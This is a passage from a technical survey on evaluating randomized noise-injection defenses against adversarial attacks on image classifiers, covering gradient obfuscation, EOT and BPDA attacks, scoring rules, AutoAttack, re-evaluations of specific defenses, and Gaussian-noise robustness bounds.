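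Adding noise to an otherwise smooth network produces only stochastic gradients, which are correct on average, so an attacker can overcome the noise by averaging more samples. Averaging does not repair a shattered gradient, because every sample has the same fault. Thermometer encoding, a deterministic defense that turns each color value into a row of zeros and ones, had 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its designers' attack but 0% under BPDA. Tests of a defense that combines noise with rounding have to use BPDA and EOT together.

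Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs of trouble:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget does not increase the attack's success.

They warned that the signs might not catch every case. Researchers proposing noise defenses nevertheless began to treat the absence of all five as proof, a habit that Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticize in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. The worked case above shows how a noise defense could pass. An attack with $K = 1$ still makes progress, so more steps and a larger budget both help it, and the noise hampers black-box attacks too. All the comparisons therefore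 come out in the expected order, even though the attack is far weaker than it could be.

### Checking that the attack works

A failed attack is evidence of robustness only if the attack was capable of succeeding. For randomized defenses, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises first fixing the randomness to a single draw for both the attack and the test, which makes the network deterministic. If the designers credit the noise for the robustness, an attack on this network should succeed. If it fails, the attack probably has a fault, which the evaluator should fix before continuing. The evaluator then gradually restores the randomness and confirms that the attack's success begins to fall.

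A frozen draw also allows a search that needs no gradients. With fresh noise at every query, an unlucky draw would look like an adversarial point. Lucas and colleagues pick one to six random directions in the space of images and test a grid of points along them. They then compare the images for which the grid and PGD each find an adversarial example. On an undefended network, PGD with ten restarts found all the vulnerable images. On a deterministic defense already known to obfuscate gradients, a single PGD run found 63% of the vulnerable images and the grid found 95%.

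The next check is whether the attack has converged. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of attack steps to see whether success increases. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, they expect white-box attacks to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, and they note that few realistic attackers would have the compute for 100 steps but not 1,000. For $K$ they say only that an attacker often has to repeat each step several times to get a reliable estimate. The doubling test also applies to $K$, which the evaluator can raise until robust accuracy stops falling. A paper that reports one value of $K$, without a curve, doesn't show whether 10 more draws per step would have changed the result. Because steps and draws can partly replace each other, it makes sense to vary both, along with the step size.

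Transfer attacks avoid the noisy gradient. The attacker makes adversarial examples on a similar deterministic network, typically the base classifier without its noise, and tries them on the defended one. Carlini and colleagues also suggest using an adversarially trained network, or several networks at once, as the source. If transferred examples work better than the white-box attack, the white-box attack needs improvement.

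They recommend gradient-free attacks for the same purpose, but warn that existing ones did badly on randomized models. If such an attack succeeds where a white-box attack fails, the white-box attack was weak, but its failure is little evidence that a noise defense is robust.

Evaluators should also state what they assume the attacker knows about the noise. Carlini and colleagues allow a defense to keep something secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot work it out from the outputs. New noise drawn for each prediction meets both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to the network's output fails the second, because an attacker could recover it by comparing observed outputs with expected ones.

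They call their own checklist neither necessary nor sufficient, and note that adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses, fails some of its items.

### How the scoring rule changes the number

Once the attack is chosen, the evaluator has to combine the classifier's random answers into one number. Suppose the evaluator tests a two-class classifier on only three attacked images, which it labels correctly with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1.

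| What counts as correct | First image | Second image | Third image | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over fresh draws | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 53% |
| Right on all of 10 draws | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 12% |
| Right at least once in 10 draws | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 88% |
| Majority vote over very many draws | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| Right on four checks in a row | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 26% |

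The average accuracy over fresh draws estimates one minus the adversarial risk under single-draw prediction, so it matches the formal definition. It also takes little compute, because with 10,000 test images, one fresh draw per image gives a standard error of at most half a percentage point.

Counting an image as correct only if the classifier gets it right on every draw models a persistent attacker who resubmits the same image. The opposite rule counts an image as correct if the classifier gets it right even once, which strongly favors the defense. Athalye and colleagues used this rule to make their successes harder to dispute. Their attack on random resizing and padding reduced accuracy to 0% even though an image had to fool the classifier ten times out of ten. The rule is acceptable in an attack paper, but a defense paper that used it would greatly overstate the defense's robustness.

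*Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that a fair test must use the averaged classifier, so an attack succeeds only if the image fools an average over enough draws to approximate the expected scores. Evaluations at the time often used a single draw, or the same 10 to 30 draws per prediction as the attack. The evaluator should score the prediction rule that the designer proposes to deploy. The paper's criterion is therefore right for a defense that averages its scores in use, but wrong for a single-draw defense, whose users are also exposed to errors from unlucky draws.

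Attack success rates usually leave out images that the classifier got wrong before the attack. If clean accuracy is 80% and the attack succeeds on half of the correctly classified images, robust accuracy is 40%, not 50%. Noise often lowers clean accuracy, and comparing success rates can overlook that loss.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack was built for deterministic classifiers, and the way it counts errors produces the last row of the table. It runs its attacks one after another and stops counting an image as robust as soon as the classifier gets it wrong once. This is correct for a deterministic network, because one error proves that the image is adversarial. A randomized classifier draws new noise at each check, so AutoAttack can count one unlucky draw as a successful attack.

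The same habit can also overstate robustness. AutoAttack stops working on an image once it has recorded an error, so it may save a perturbation that fooled the classifier on one draw of the noise but would fail on most others. If the evaluator then tests the saved images on fresh draws, the classifier labels many of them correctly. *AutoAttackFix* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) changed the selection to evaluate each candidate 20 times and keep the one with the lowest accuracy, which raised attack success by up to 10 percentage points. Twenty evaluations still leave a standard error of about 11 points for an image that the classifier gets right half the time. The selected candidate's low accuracy is often partly due to chance, so the final score should also be measured on fresh draws.

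AutoAttack has a version for random models, which runs only two self-adjusting forms of PGD, one with the usual loss and one with a loss built from differences between class scores. It averages 20 draws per gradient. By the calculation above, that would be too few for accurate steps if $V$ were 49 times the squared mean gradient. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) ran the standard version of AutoAttack with 10 draws per gradient on classifiers that apply random image transformations, and it did much worse than a plain EOT attack. One reason may be that AutoAttack shortens its steps when the loss stops improving, and noise in the loss can trigger this too early.

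The public leaderboard RobustBench avoids these problems by accepting only defenses whose predictions are fully deterministic. It also requires that their gradients are generally not zero and that they run no optimization loop when they predict. The stated reason is that defenses that break these rules, except those with provable guarantees, often only make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. The rules keep the leaderboard's entries comparable, but they leave noise injection classifiers without a shared ranking, so readers have to compare papers that use different attacks, values of $K$ and scoring rules.

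### What broad re-evaluations found

Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2020) compared three defenses that randomize the image before classification in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*. The first crops and rescales the image at random. The second samples many points around the image and takes a vote. The third, their own, adds uniform noise to each pixel and then simplifies the image, for example by reducing the number of colors.

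On ImageNet, noise helped considerably against attackers who knew the network but not the defense. Color reduction alone kept an average accuracy of 30.6% over nine attacks. Adding noise raised this to 68.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 69.4% to 63%. Noise without color reduction did about as well, at 67.8%. On handwritten digits, however, adding noise slightly lowered the corresponding average, from 62.7% to 61.0%.

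Adaptive attacks with EOT, BPDA or both defeated all three defenses, but they needed more iterations and made larger changes to the image. Without randomness, fewer than 20 iterations gave the attacker's chosen class a probability of 0.8. With the noisier version of Sharad and colleagues' own defense, it took about 140 iterations to reach 0.6. They suggest that this may be enough protection where attackers have little time or can make only small changes. The extra iterations are weak protection, since a white-box attacker can usually run thousands. The larger perturbations matter more, because an attack with a fixed limit on perturbation size might then fail on some images. But an attack with noisy gradients often takes an indirect path, so its perturbations may be larger than necessary.

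Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) asked in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* whether EOT had been necessary. They repeated published attacks on five defenses with one random draw per step, adjusting the number and size of the steps.

| Defense | Gradients per image with EOT | Success with EOT | Gradients without EOT | Success without EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
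| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Random activation pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Discontinuous activation function | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Detector based on Gaussian noise | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

The discontinuous activation function is deterministic, and the attackers used random samples only to smooth its gradients. The result for the randomized defenses fits the calculation with 100 small steps. These defenses' gradients varied so little that PGD's own averaging was enough, and the original evaluations had failed because they used too few or badly chosen steps.

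Stronger noise does make EOT worthwhile. With Gaussian input noise of standard deviation 0.5 on ImageNet, Gao and colleagues gave the attacker 1,000 gradients per image to force a chosen wrong label. The attack succeeded on 40.3% of images with 100 steps of 10 draws each, and on 34.8% with 1,000 steps of one draw each. At a standard deviation of 0.25, ordinary PGD did well if it ran for more steps.

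They argue more broadly that such defenses gain robustness by making the network err, and lose it as training teaches the network to ignore the noise. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they fine-tuned networks on images transformed by up to six random operations. Clean accuracy rose above 90%, but attack success also rose, to nearly 100%. With Gaussian noise of 0.3 or more, attackers found it almost impossible to force a chosen label before fine-tuning and much easier afterwards.

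*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* also proves the trade-off in a simple model. The inputs are single numbers from two classes, centered at −1 and 1 with standard deviation 1, and the attacker can move each input by 1. The defense adds noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The paper's appendix derives the accuracies, where robust accuracy means the share of initially correct answers that stay correct under attack.

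| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy among initially correct inputs | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Noise, threshold unchanged | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Noise, threshold adjusted to it | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Adjusted, majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how much the apparent robustness depends on the choice of measure. At this budget the noise protects no additional inputs and only lowers the clean accuracy by which the calculation divides. This supports the view that the apparent robustness comes from errors, but the proof is limited because its model has one dimension and one threshold. In that model, as in the earlier one-dimensional example, noise cannot produce networks that fail in different directions. A vote over noisy copies of a real image may differ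 from the base classifier's answer, so the theorem does not rule out a gain in many dimensions.

Other re-evaluations reached mostly similar conclusions. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes that defenses without a principled reason for their randomness "rarely benefit from its addition". *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* found little robustness on the ten-class subset of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, however, it found substantial robustness even under its own stronger attack, and adversarial training increased that robustness further.

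Lucas and colleagues tested whether randomness helps by fixing the random seed of three defenses. A vote over copies of the input with Gaussian noise added was equally robust with a fixed or random seed when it used about five or more copies. A defense that adds noise and then refines the image with an energy-based model (one that also scores how natural an image looks) behaved almost identically with either seed.

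The exception was DiffPure, which adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images. It kept 88% accuracy with fresh noise and 67% with fixed noise. Alternating between two noise patterns raised accuracy to 83%, and alternating between three raised it to 88%. An attacker who knew the two or three patterns could average the gradients over them, so much of the difference may come from using an attack that follows one pattern at a time. Lucas and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a randomized defense also evaluate a deterministic counterpart.

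## Noise added to the input during training and prediction

Adding noise to the input during training changes the weights a network learns, while adding it at prediction changes the input the network classifies but not the weights. Only noise at prediction can make the attacker's gradients random. Most input-noise defenses add noise at both stages, so it isn't possible to tell from their accuracy under attack which effect is responsible.

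### What noise does in training

Let $L(x)$ be the loss on an image $x$ with its correct label, and let each training step add Gaussian noise $\eta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel. If the noise is small, a Taylor expansion gives

$$L(x+\eta) \approx L(x) + \nabla L(x)^\top \eta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^\top H(x)\,\eta,$$

where $H(x)$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. Averaged over the noise, the middle term vanishes because positive and negative values of $\eta$ are equally likely. In the last term, the noise on different pixels is uncorrelated, so only the diagonal entries of $H$ survive, each multiplied by $\sigma^2$:

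$$\mathbb{E}\,L(x+\eta) \approx L(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H(x).$$

The trace, $\mathrm{tr}\,H$, is the sum of those diagonal entries. Training with small noise therefore minimizes the ordinary loss plus a penalty on its curvature.

Bishop showed that this amounts to a penalty on slopes. For a network with output $f(x)$, target $t$ and squared error $\frac{1}{2}(f(x)-t)^2$, the trace is

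$$\mathrm{tr}\,H = \sum_i \Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2 + (f(x)-t)\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

The second sum can be negative, but it is negligible near the minimum when the noise is small. A network that minimizes the squared error outputs the average target for each input, so $f(x)-t$ averages to zero for each input, and small noise moves the minimum only slightly. The remaining penalty is $\sigma^2/2$ times the squared length of the gradient, a form of Tikhonov regularization, which is a classical way of discouraging steep functions. The argument requires small noise, plenty of data and a network flexible enough to come close to the ideal minimum. For a unit that computes a weighted sum $w^\top x$, the result is exact at any noise level, and the penalty is $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\|w\|_2^2$.

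Classifiers usually train on a different loss, cross-entropy, for which Bishop derived a similar penalty. With two classes and a network that turns a score $a$ into a probability $p$ through the logistic function, it simplifies to

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,p(1-p)\sum_i \Big(\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when the network gives one class a probability of 99%. Training noise therefore does little to reduce the slope of the score around images that the network already classifies confidently, even if the slope is steep enough for an attacker to change the predicted class.

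An attacker exploits the first-order change in the loss, which averages out under random noise. With an L-infinity budget of $\epsilon$, the best small step matches the sign of every gradient component and raises the loss by about $\epsilon\|\nabla L\|_1$. Training with small noise penalizes this term only indirectly, through the curvature of the loss. This agrees with the control experiment of Goodfellow and colleagues, in which training on random noise barely changed the error rate under attack.

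Defenses often use noise too large for the expansion to be accurate. At $\sigma = 0.1$, a noise vector for a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 5.5, whereas an attack that uses the whole 8/255 budget has a length of 1.74. A deep network is unlikely to be close to quadratic over such distances. Training then lowers the average loss over noisy images that are all far from the original.

### What fresh noise at prediction adds

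When the classifier adds fresh Gaussian noise to the image at each prediction, the probability of a label is the fraction of the Gaussian distribution around the image that lies in that label's region. An attacker can shift the center of this distribution by changing the image, but can't control which sample is drawn from it.

How much the noise helps depends on the shape of the decision boundary. The noise vector has a length of 5.5, but its standard deviation along any one direction is only 0.1. A full attack moves the image by 1.74, or about 17 standard deviations, in a direction the attacker chooses. If the boundary near the image is flat and the attack moves the image straight toward it, usually either almost all of the noisy copies cross it or almost none do, so the noise makes little difference. Noise can help a lot where wrong answers occupy thin or scattered regions, because it may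 push an attacked image out of them in one of the thousands of other directions.

Xie and colleagues randomly resized and padded images, an early example of adding randomness only at prediction. In one experiment, they padded 330-pixel-wide images to 331 pixels, which allows four positions for the image. They built attacks against three of the positions and tested on the fourth. Under DeepFool, an attack that stops just past the decision boundary, one network kept 97.2% accuracy on images it had originally classified correctly. Under an attack that takes a single large gradient step, its accuracy was 38.8%. Shifting the image by one pixel undid most perturbations that had barely succeeded, but far fewer of the larger ones.

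Random resizing and padding, combined with an adversarially trained network, came second among 107 entries in a 2017 defense competition. It scored 0.924, against 0.773 for the adversarially trained network alone. The competition ran the same attacked images against every defense, so nobody had tailored the images to this one. Athalye and colleagues defeated the random layers with an attack adapted to them.

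### Noise followed by a filter

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness*, add noise and then partly remove it with a bilateral filter. The filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors, giving less weight to those that are far away or differently colored. This smooths flat areas and preserves edges.

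Their argument for combining the two is geometric. They fix the total volume of wrongly classified points within the attacker's reach and ask which shape of that volume would defeat each defense:

- An ideal filter pulls an attacked image back toward the original. It fails if the wrong answers form a thin filament that extends almost to the original image, because the attacker then needs only a tiny perturbation.
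- Noise easily knocks an image out of a thin filament. It fails if the wrong answers form a thick ball around the attacked image.

To defeat both, the attacker needs a thick ball close to the original image, which takes up more volume than either shape needs alone.

The argument assumes a filter that leaves clean images unchanged, and Stalder and colleagues acknowledge that no real filter does. It also covers only wrong answers within the attacker's budget. Their noise has a variance of 0.032, or a standard deviation of about 0.18, so on CIFAR-10 it has a length of about 10 and moves the image far beyond that budget. They assume that wrong answers are rare at that distance but don't measure this.

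The experiments add noise to the input first, then run the filter 10 to 20 times in training and up to 100 times at prediction. The ablation uses a small standard network on CIFAR-10, without adversarial training, and runs the filter 10 times in both phases.

| Preprocessing | Clean accuracy | 10-step attack, one draw per step | 50-step attack, two draws per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
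| Filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |

Under the 10-step attack, the combination raises accuracy by about 36 percentage points, while the two separate gains add up to 26. Stalder and colleagues call this supralinear. Adding percentages is a loose test of synergy, because accuracy with the filter alone is near zero, and a filter that forced the attacker to make somewhat larger changes might still show almost no gain there. The effect disappeared on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where accuracy was 38.2% with noise alone and 37.9% with the combination. The last column of the table is more worrying for the defense, because a modestly stronger attack halved the accuracy of both noisy versions.

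Stalder and colleagues also added the preprocessing to adversarially trained wide residual networks (WRNs), whose names give the number of layers and the width.

| Network | AutoAttack, no preprocessing | AutoAttack, with preprocessing | AutoAttack with EOT, with preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4 | 58.28% | 67.24% | 62.36% |
| WRN-28-10, long training | 64.40% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
| WRN-82-12 | 71.41% | 74.32% | 73.00% |

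The WRN-82-12 result without preprocessing comes from earlier work that used three times as much generated training data. Stalder and colleagues compare their 74.32% with the 73.71% of the best earlier deterministic network of this kind. Their lead disappears when the attack averages over the noise, although their network is about half the size and took far less computation to train.

The researchers suspect that the filter partly masks gradients. The gain from preprocessing was especially large for L2 attacks and for perturbation budgets beyond 8/255. To bypass the masking, they designed an attack called TABPDA, which leaves out the noise and computes gradients at the filtered image. Under this attack, the extra advantage at large budgets disappeared. At the standard budget, preprocessing still gained at least 5.5 points under every attack in that comparison.

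*DIGN* reports a less favorable result from an independent test. It retrained the WRN-28-4 version and measured 59.40% accuracy under AutoAttack with 20 draws per gradient, only about one point above the 58.28% that Stalder and colleagues report without preprocessing. Some of the drop may be due to differences in training, or to AutoAttack counting a single unlucky draw as a success. The retrained system reached 61.40% under PGD, which was scored on fresh draws.

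DiffPure uses a diffusion model in place of the filter. *DiffBreak*, by Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, attributes the reported robustness of diffusion-based defenses to inaccurate gradients and improper evaluation.

### Filters trained to give different gradients

A designer can try to keep one perturbation from fooling many random versions of a classifier by making those versions vulnerable in different directions. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) does this by choosing at random among four small learned filters in front of a frozen ImageNet classifier. Training penalizes the squared cosine between gradients that pass through different filters, which pushes the gradients toward right angles.

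With perturbations of up to 4/255, the ResNet version had 53.78% accuracy under PGD with EOT and 50.12% under AutoAttack with EOT, compared with 84.66% on clean images. When the filters were trained without the separation penalties, accuracy under the same PGD attack was only 3.70%, so the penalties made that attack less effective.

The theorem behind the method covers only perturbations made for a single filter, but an EOT attacker uses all four filters. Suppose the four gradients have equal length and are perpendicular. A small step along their average then raises the loss through each filter half as fast as a step of the same L2 length along that filter's own gradient. For $n$ filters the fraction is $1/\sqrt{n}$. Four perpendicular gradients therefore give limited protection against small steps, and an attacker can compute their average exactly. Gaussian noise allows unlimited different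 draws, so it could in principle weaken a shared perturbation much further, and its average gradient is harder to estimate.

### DIGN: adapters trained under noise

*DIGN*, from November 2026, reports that gradients from different noise draws can become almost perpendicular without any penalty that asks for it. The designers build the system in four stages:

1. They train a WRN-28-4 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that rewards the network for giving similar predictions on clean and attacked images. This network is the backbone, and they then freeze all its weights.
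2. They insert a tiny network, called an adapter, before the ReLU in each of 3,600 channels. An adapter receives one activation and adds a correction to it. All the adapters together increase the number of parameters by about 6%. They start with a correction of zero, so at first the backbone behaves as before.
3. They train only the adapters, with Gaussian noise of $\sigma = 0.1$ on the input. The training attack takes 10 PGD steps and averages four draws per step.
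4. After training, they insert 50 passes of a bilateral filter between the noise and the network.

The finished system has only about six million parameters and makes each prediction from a single draw of noise. Its 76.11% accuracy under AutoAttack is slightly higher than the 75.28% of the most robust model in Bunzel's survey of RobustBench, though the attacks differ. The same method raised AutoAttack accuracy from 23.20% to 46.16% on CIFAR-100 and from 15.43% to 35.47% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and larger images. Clean accuracy on those two datasets fell by about four and five percentage points, respectively.

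The ablations on CIFAR-10 separate noise in training from noise at prediction.

| System | Noise in adapter training | Noise at prediction | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | no adapters | no | 46.99% |
| Backbone | no adapters | yes | 39.04% |
| Backbone with adapters | no | no | 45.45% |
| Backbone with adapters | yes | no | 37.38% |
| Backbone with adapters | yes | yes | 69.99% |
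| Backbone with adapters and filter | yes | yes | 76.11% |

Adding input noise to the unmodified backbone lowers its robust accuracy by eight points. Adapters trained without noise don't help either. The gain appears only when the adapters are trained with noise and the noise is kept during prediction. Training the whole network from scratch with noise and adapters gave 45.95% robust accuracy, so freezing a robust backbone also seems to matter.

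### Does the gain survive a better attack?

With the noise switched off, the adapters make the network easier to attack. Its accuracy under attack is 37.38%, almost ten points below the backbone it started from, while its clean accuracy stayed at 81.90%. Much of the gain would have remained if noisy training had moved the decision boundary away from the images, as a regularizer should.

Two explanations are consistent with this result. The wrong answers around an image may lie in thin regions that noisy inputs rarely land in, in which case the noisy classifier is more robust than the noise-free one. Or the noise may prevent the attack from finding perturbations that would fool the classifier on most draws of the noise. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the designers used a version of AutoAttack that tries specific wrong classes in turn against deterministic systems but not against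 randomized ones.

A stronger attack on the noisy system can help decide between them. Without the filter, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 74.90% with 5 draws per step, 70.33% with 20 and 68.67% with 30. Accuracy fell by about 2.3 points per doubling of draws between 5 and 20, and by about 2.8 points per doubling between 20 and 30, with no sign of leveling off.

The gradients may explain this result. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, the designers compared the gradients from 32 noise draws per image, again without the filter. The mean cosine similarity between the gradients from two draws was 0.00095, compared with 0.43 for the unmodified backbone with noise and 0.51 for the network trained from scratch.

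These cosines roughly indicate how many draws an attacker needs. If all gradients have similar lengths, the mean cosine is about $\|\bar g\|^2/(\|\bar g\|^2 + V)$, where $\bar g$ is the mean gradient and $V$ the variance across draws. A mean cosine of 0.00095 then makes $V$ about 1,050 times $\|\bar g\|^2$. Averaging $K$ draws leaves a squared error of $V/K$, which determines the quality of each attack step. The middle columns below are calculated from the paper's numbers under the same simplifying assumptions as the earlier table of draws, and the accuracies are the paper's measurements.

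| Draws per step | Cosine with the true mean gradient | Pixels moved the right way | PGD accuracy, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.07 | 53% | 74.90% |
| 20 | 0.14 | 55% | 70.33% |
| 30 | 0.17 | 57% | 68.67% |
| 2,000 | 0.81 | 92% | not measured |

Even with 30 draws, each step moves pixels in the right direction only slightly more often than chance. For the backbone with noise but no adapters, the same calculation gives a cosine of 0.97 with 20 draws. Part of the 31-point difference between the two systems in the ablation table may therefore arise because the attacker could estimate the right direction much less accurately for the first system. Athalye and colleagues found that 10 draws per step gave useful gradients against random pruning, but the number needed evidently depends on the defense.

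The attack's 20 steps average out some of the noise, but not much, because each step is a quarter of the whole perturbation budget. AutoAttack takes 100 steps with 20 noise draws each and uses more gradients in total. Accuracy under AutoAttack was still 69.99%, even though it counts errors caused by unlucky noise draws as successful attacks.

The cosines could also mean that DIGN offers real protection. A small mean gradient is hard to estimate, but it also limits the damage from a small perturbation shared across noise draws. To first order, a step along the mean gradient raises the expected loss only about 3% as fast as separate steps for each draw would on average. However, the cosines do not measure the gradients' lengths, and if the slope is very steep, 3% of it may be enough for an attack to succeed. They also do not describe the loss farther from the image.

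The designers answer the concern about sampling with three results for the complete system, which includes the filter:

- PGD accuracy fell only from 80.49% with 5 draws to 79.67% with 30, and it was almost level after 10.
- Square, an attack that uses class scores instead of gradients, left 75.69% after up to 5,000 queries per image, each averaged over 20 draws.
- An adapted version of TABPDA, which switches off the noise while it builds the perturbation, left 75.81%.

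The leveling off of the curve is the most relevant of these, since the gradient cosines above are for the unfiltered system and may not hold for the filtered one. But a curve can level off either because the attack has converged or because the extra draws are still far too few to improve the attack. The long chain of computations in fifty filter passes can also weaken or distort the gradient, even when the attacker computes it exactly.

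TABPDA avoids both difficulties by computing gradients as if the filter left the image unchanged and by using no noise, so it attacks a different classifier. The average of the network's gradients over noisy images may not resemble its gradient at a noise-free image, especially for adapters trained only on noisy images. The paper does not report a more direct test, which would combine TABPDA's treatment of the filter with gradients averaged over many noise draws. Square uses no gradients, but it has to compare noisy scores, and gradient-free attacks have a poor record against randomized models.

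The results for L2 attacks give another reason for caution. An attack with a budget of 0.5 lowered the backbone's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.19% to 58.18%, but DIGN's only from 82.31% to 82.22%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the L2 attack had no measurable effect on DIGN, which scored 42.30% on clean images and 42.32% under attack. Either the system is almost immune to such changes or the attack did not work. Provable guarantees can't settle which explanation is right, because with noise of 0.1 they cover only changes with an L2 length up to about 0.3, even for an image that the classifier labels correctly on 99.9% of draws. A working attack should eventually succeed if given a much larger budget, but the paper includes no such test.

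An attack with 1,000 draws per step and 100 small steps would need 100,000 gradients per image, as many as the most computationally intensive attack in Gao and colleagues' comparison. This is feasible for a few hundred images on a network this small. Freezing the noise to a single draw, as Carlini and colleagues advise, would be a check that needs less computation. No outside evaluation of DIGN appears to have been published yet, so its 76% is best treated as an upper bound that further attacks may lower considerably.

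## Robustness guarantees that follow from Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise permits a guarantee that holds for every attack within the budget, whereas robust accuracy measured under a particular attack can fall when someone finds a better one. The argument compares the distribution of noisy copies of a clean image with that of the attacked image. If the two distributions overlap enough, any network's outputs will be distributed similarly for both. Pinot and colleagues made this argument in 2019 for noise at any layer, and their 2022 journal paper extended it to randomized classifiers in general.

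### How far apart two noisy images are

The overlap between two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ determines their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set:

$$D_{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap.

Let $P$ be the distribution of $x$ plus Gaussian noise and $Q$ that of $x'$ plus the same kind of noise, where $x$ and $x'$ are an L2 distance $\epsilon$ apart. The two differ only along the line from $x$ to $x'$. On the near side of the midpoint $P$ is denser, and on the far side $Q$ is, so the set with the largest difference is the half of space nearer to $x$. A noisy copy of $x$ stays in that half unless the noise carries it more than $\epsilon/2$ toward $x'$. Its probability is therefore $\Phi(\epsilon/2\sigma)$ under $P$ and, by symmetry,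 $1 - \Phi(\epsilon/2\sigma)$ under $Q$. Subtracting gives

$$D_{TV}(P,Q) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\right) - 1.$$

### From overlap to accuracy under attack

The next step uses the data processing inequality from information theory. Passing two random quantities through the same function can't increase the total variation distance between their distributions. For a classifier, this holds because the noisy images that the base classifier labels "cat" form a set, and moving the center of the noise cloud from $x$ to $x'$ changes the probability of any set by at most $D_{TV}(P,Q)$.

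The probability of a wrong answer therefore rises by at most that amount, whichever point within the budget the attacker picks. Averaging over the data gives the bound of Pinot and colleagues on adversarial risk:

$$R_\epsilon(\mathbf{h}) \le R_0(\mathbf{h}) + 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

where $R_0$ is the risk on clean inputs. It applies to single-draw prediction, so the classifier needs only one pass through the network.

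We can check the bound on the two-pixel cat image, where the attack has an L2 length of about 0.085. With input noise of 0.05, the bound implies that the probability of "cat" can fall by at most 0.60. It fell by 0.53, from 0.92 to 0.39.

For CIFAR-10 images with pixel values from 0 to 1, the formula gives these limits on the loss of accuracy:

| Noise level | L2 budget of 0.5 | L-infinity budget of 8/255 (L2 up to 1.74) |
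|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.62 |

A limit of 0.92 is almost useless, since a classifier with 92% clean accuracy could still fall to zero. Guaranteeing a loss of at most ten percentage points at 8/255 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 7, seven times the range from black to white. Even the smaller L2 budget would require a standard deviation of about 2.

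### Ratios instead of differences

Total variation has a weakness for accurate classifiers. It allows the same increase in error whether the classifier errs on one clean draw in five or one in a thousand. Pinot and colleagues therefore also use the Rényi divergence, which depends on the ratio of the two densities $p$ and $q$:

$$D_\beta(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\beta-1}\log\int q(z)\left(\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\right)^\beta dz.$$

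The order $\beta$ is a number above 1 that controls how heavily large ratios count. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the expression approaches the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how one distribution differs from another. For the two Gaussians it equals $\beta\epsilon^2/(2\sigma^2)$, and the data processing inequality holds for it too. The resulting bound multiplies the clean risk instead of adding to it:

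$$R_\epsilon(\mathbf{h}) \le \left(e^{D_\beta} R_0(\mathbf{h})\right)^{(\beta-1)/\beta}.$$

Since Gaussian noise satisfies the condition for every $\beta$, one can choose the order that gives the lowest limit.

An even tighter bound comes from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result about the best test for telling two distributions apart. Suppose the classifier errs on a clean image with probability $q$. Of all the sets of noisy images with that probability, the one that gains most when the cloud moves lies behind a flat boundary at right angles to the move. The error under attack is then at most

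$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q) + \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

This function is concave, so the bound also holds with the average clean error in place of $q$. Pinot and colleagues mention such refinements in a remark but don't use them in their experiments. The table compares the three limits for an attack whose L2 length equals the noise level.

| Clean error | Limit from total variation | Limit from Rényi divergence, best order | Limit from Neyman-Pearson |
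|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 38.4% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 39.3% | 12.6% | 9.2% |
| 17.6% | 55.9% | 68.9% | 52.8% |

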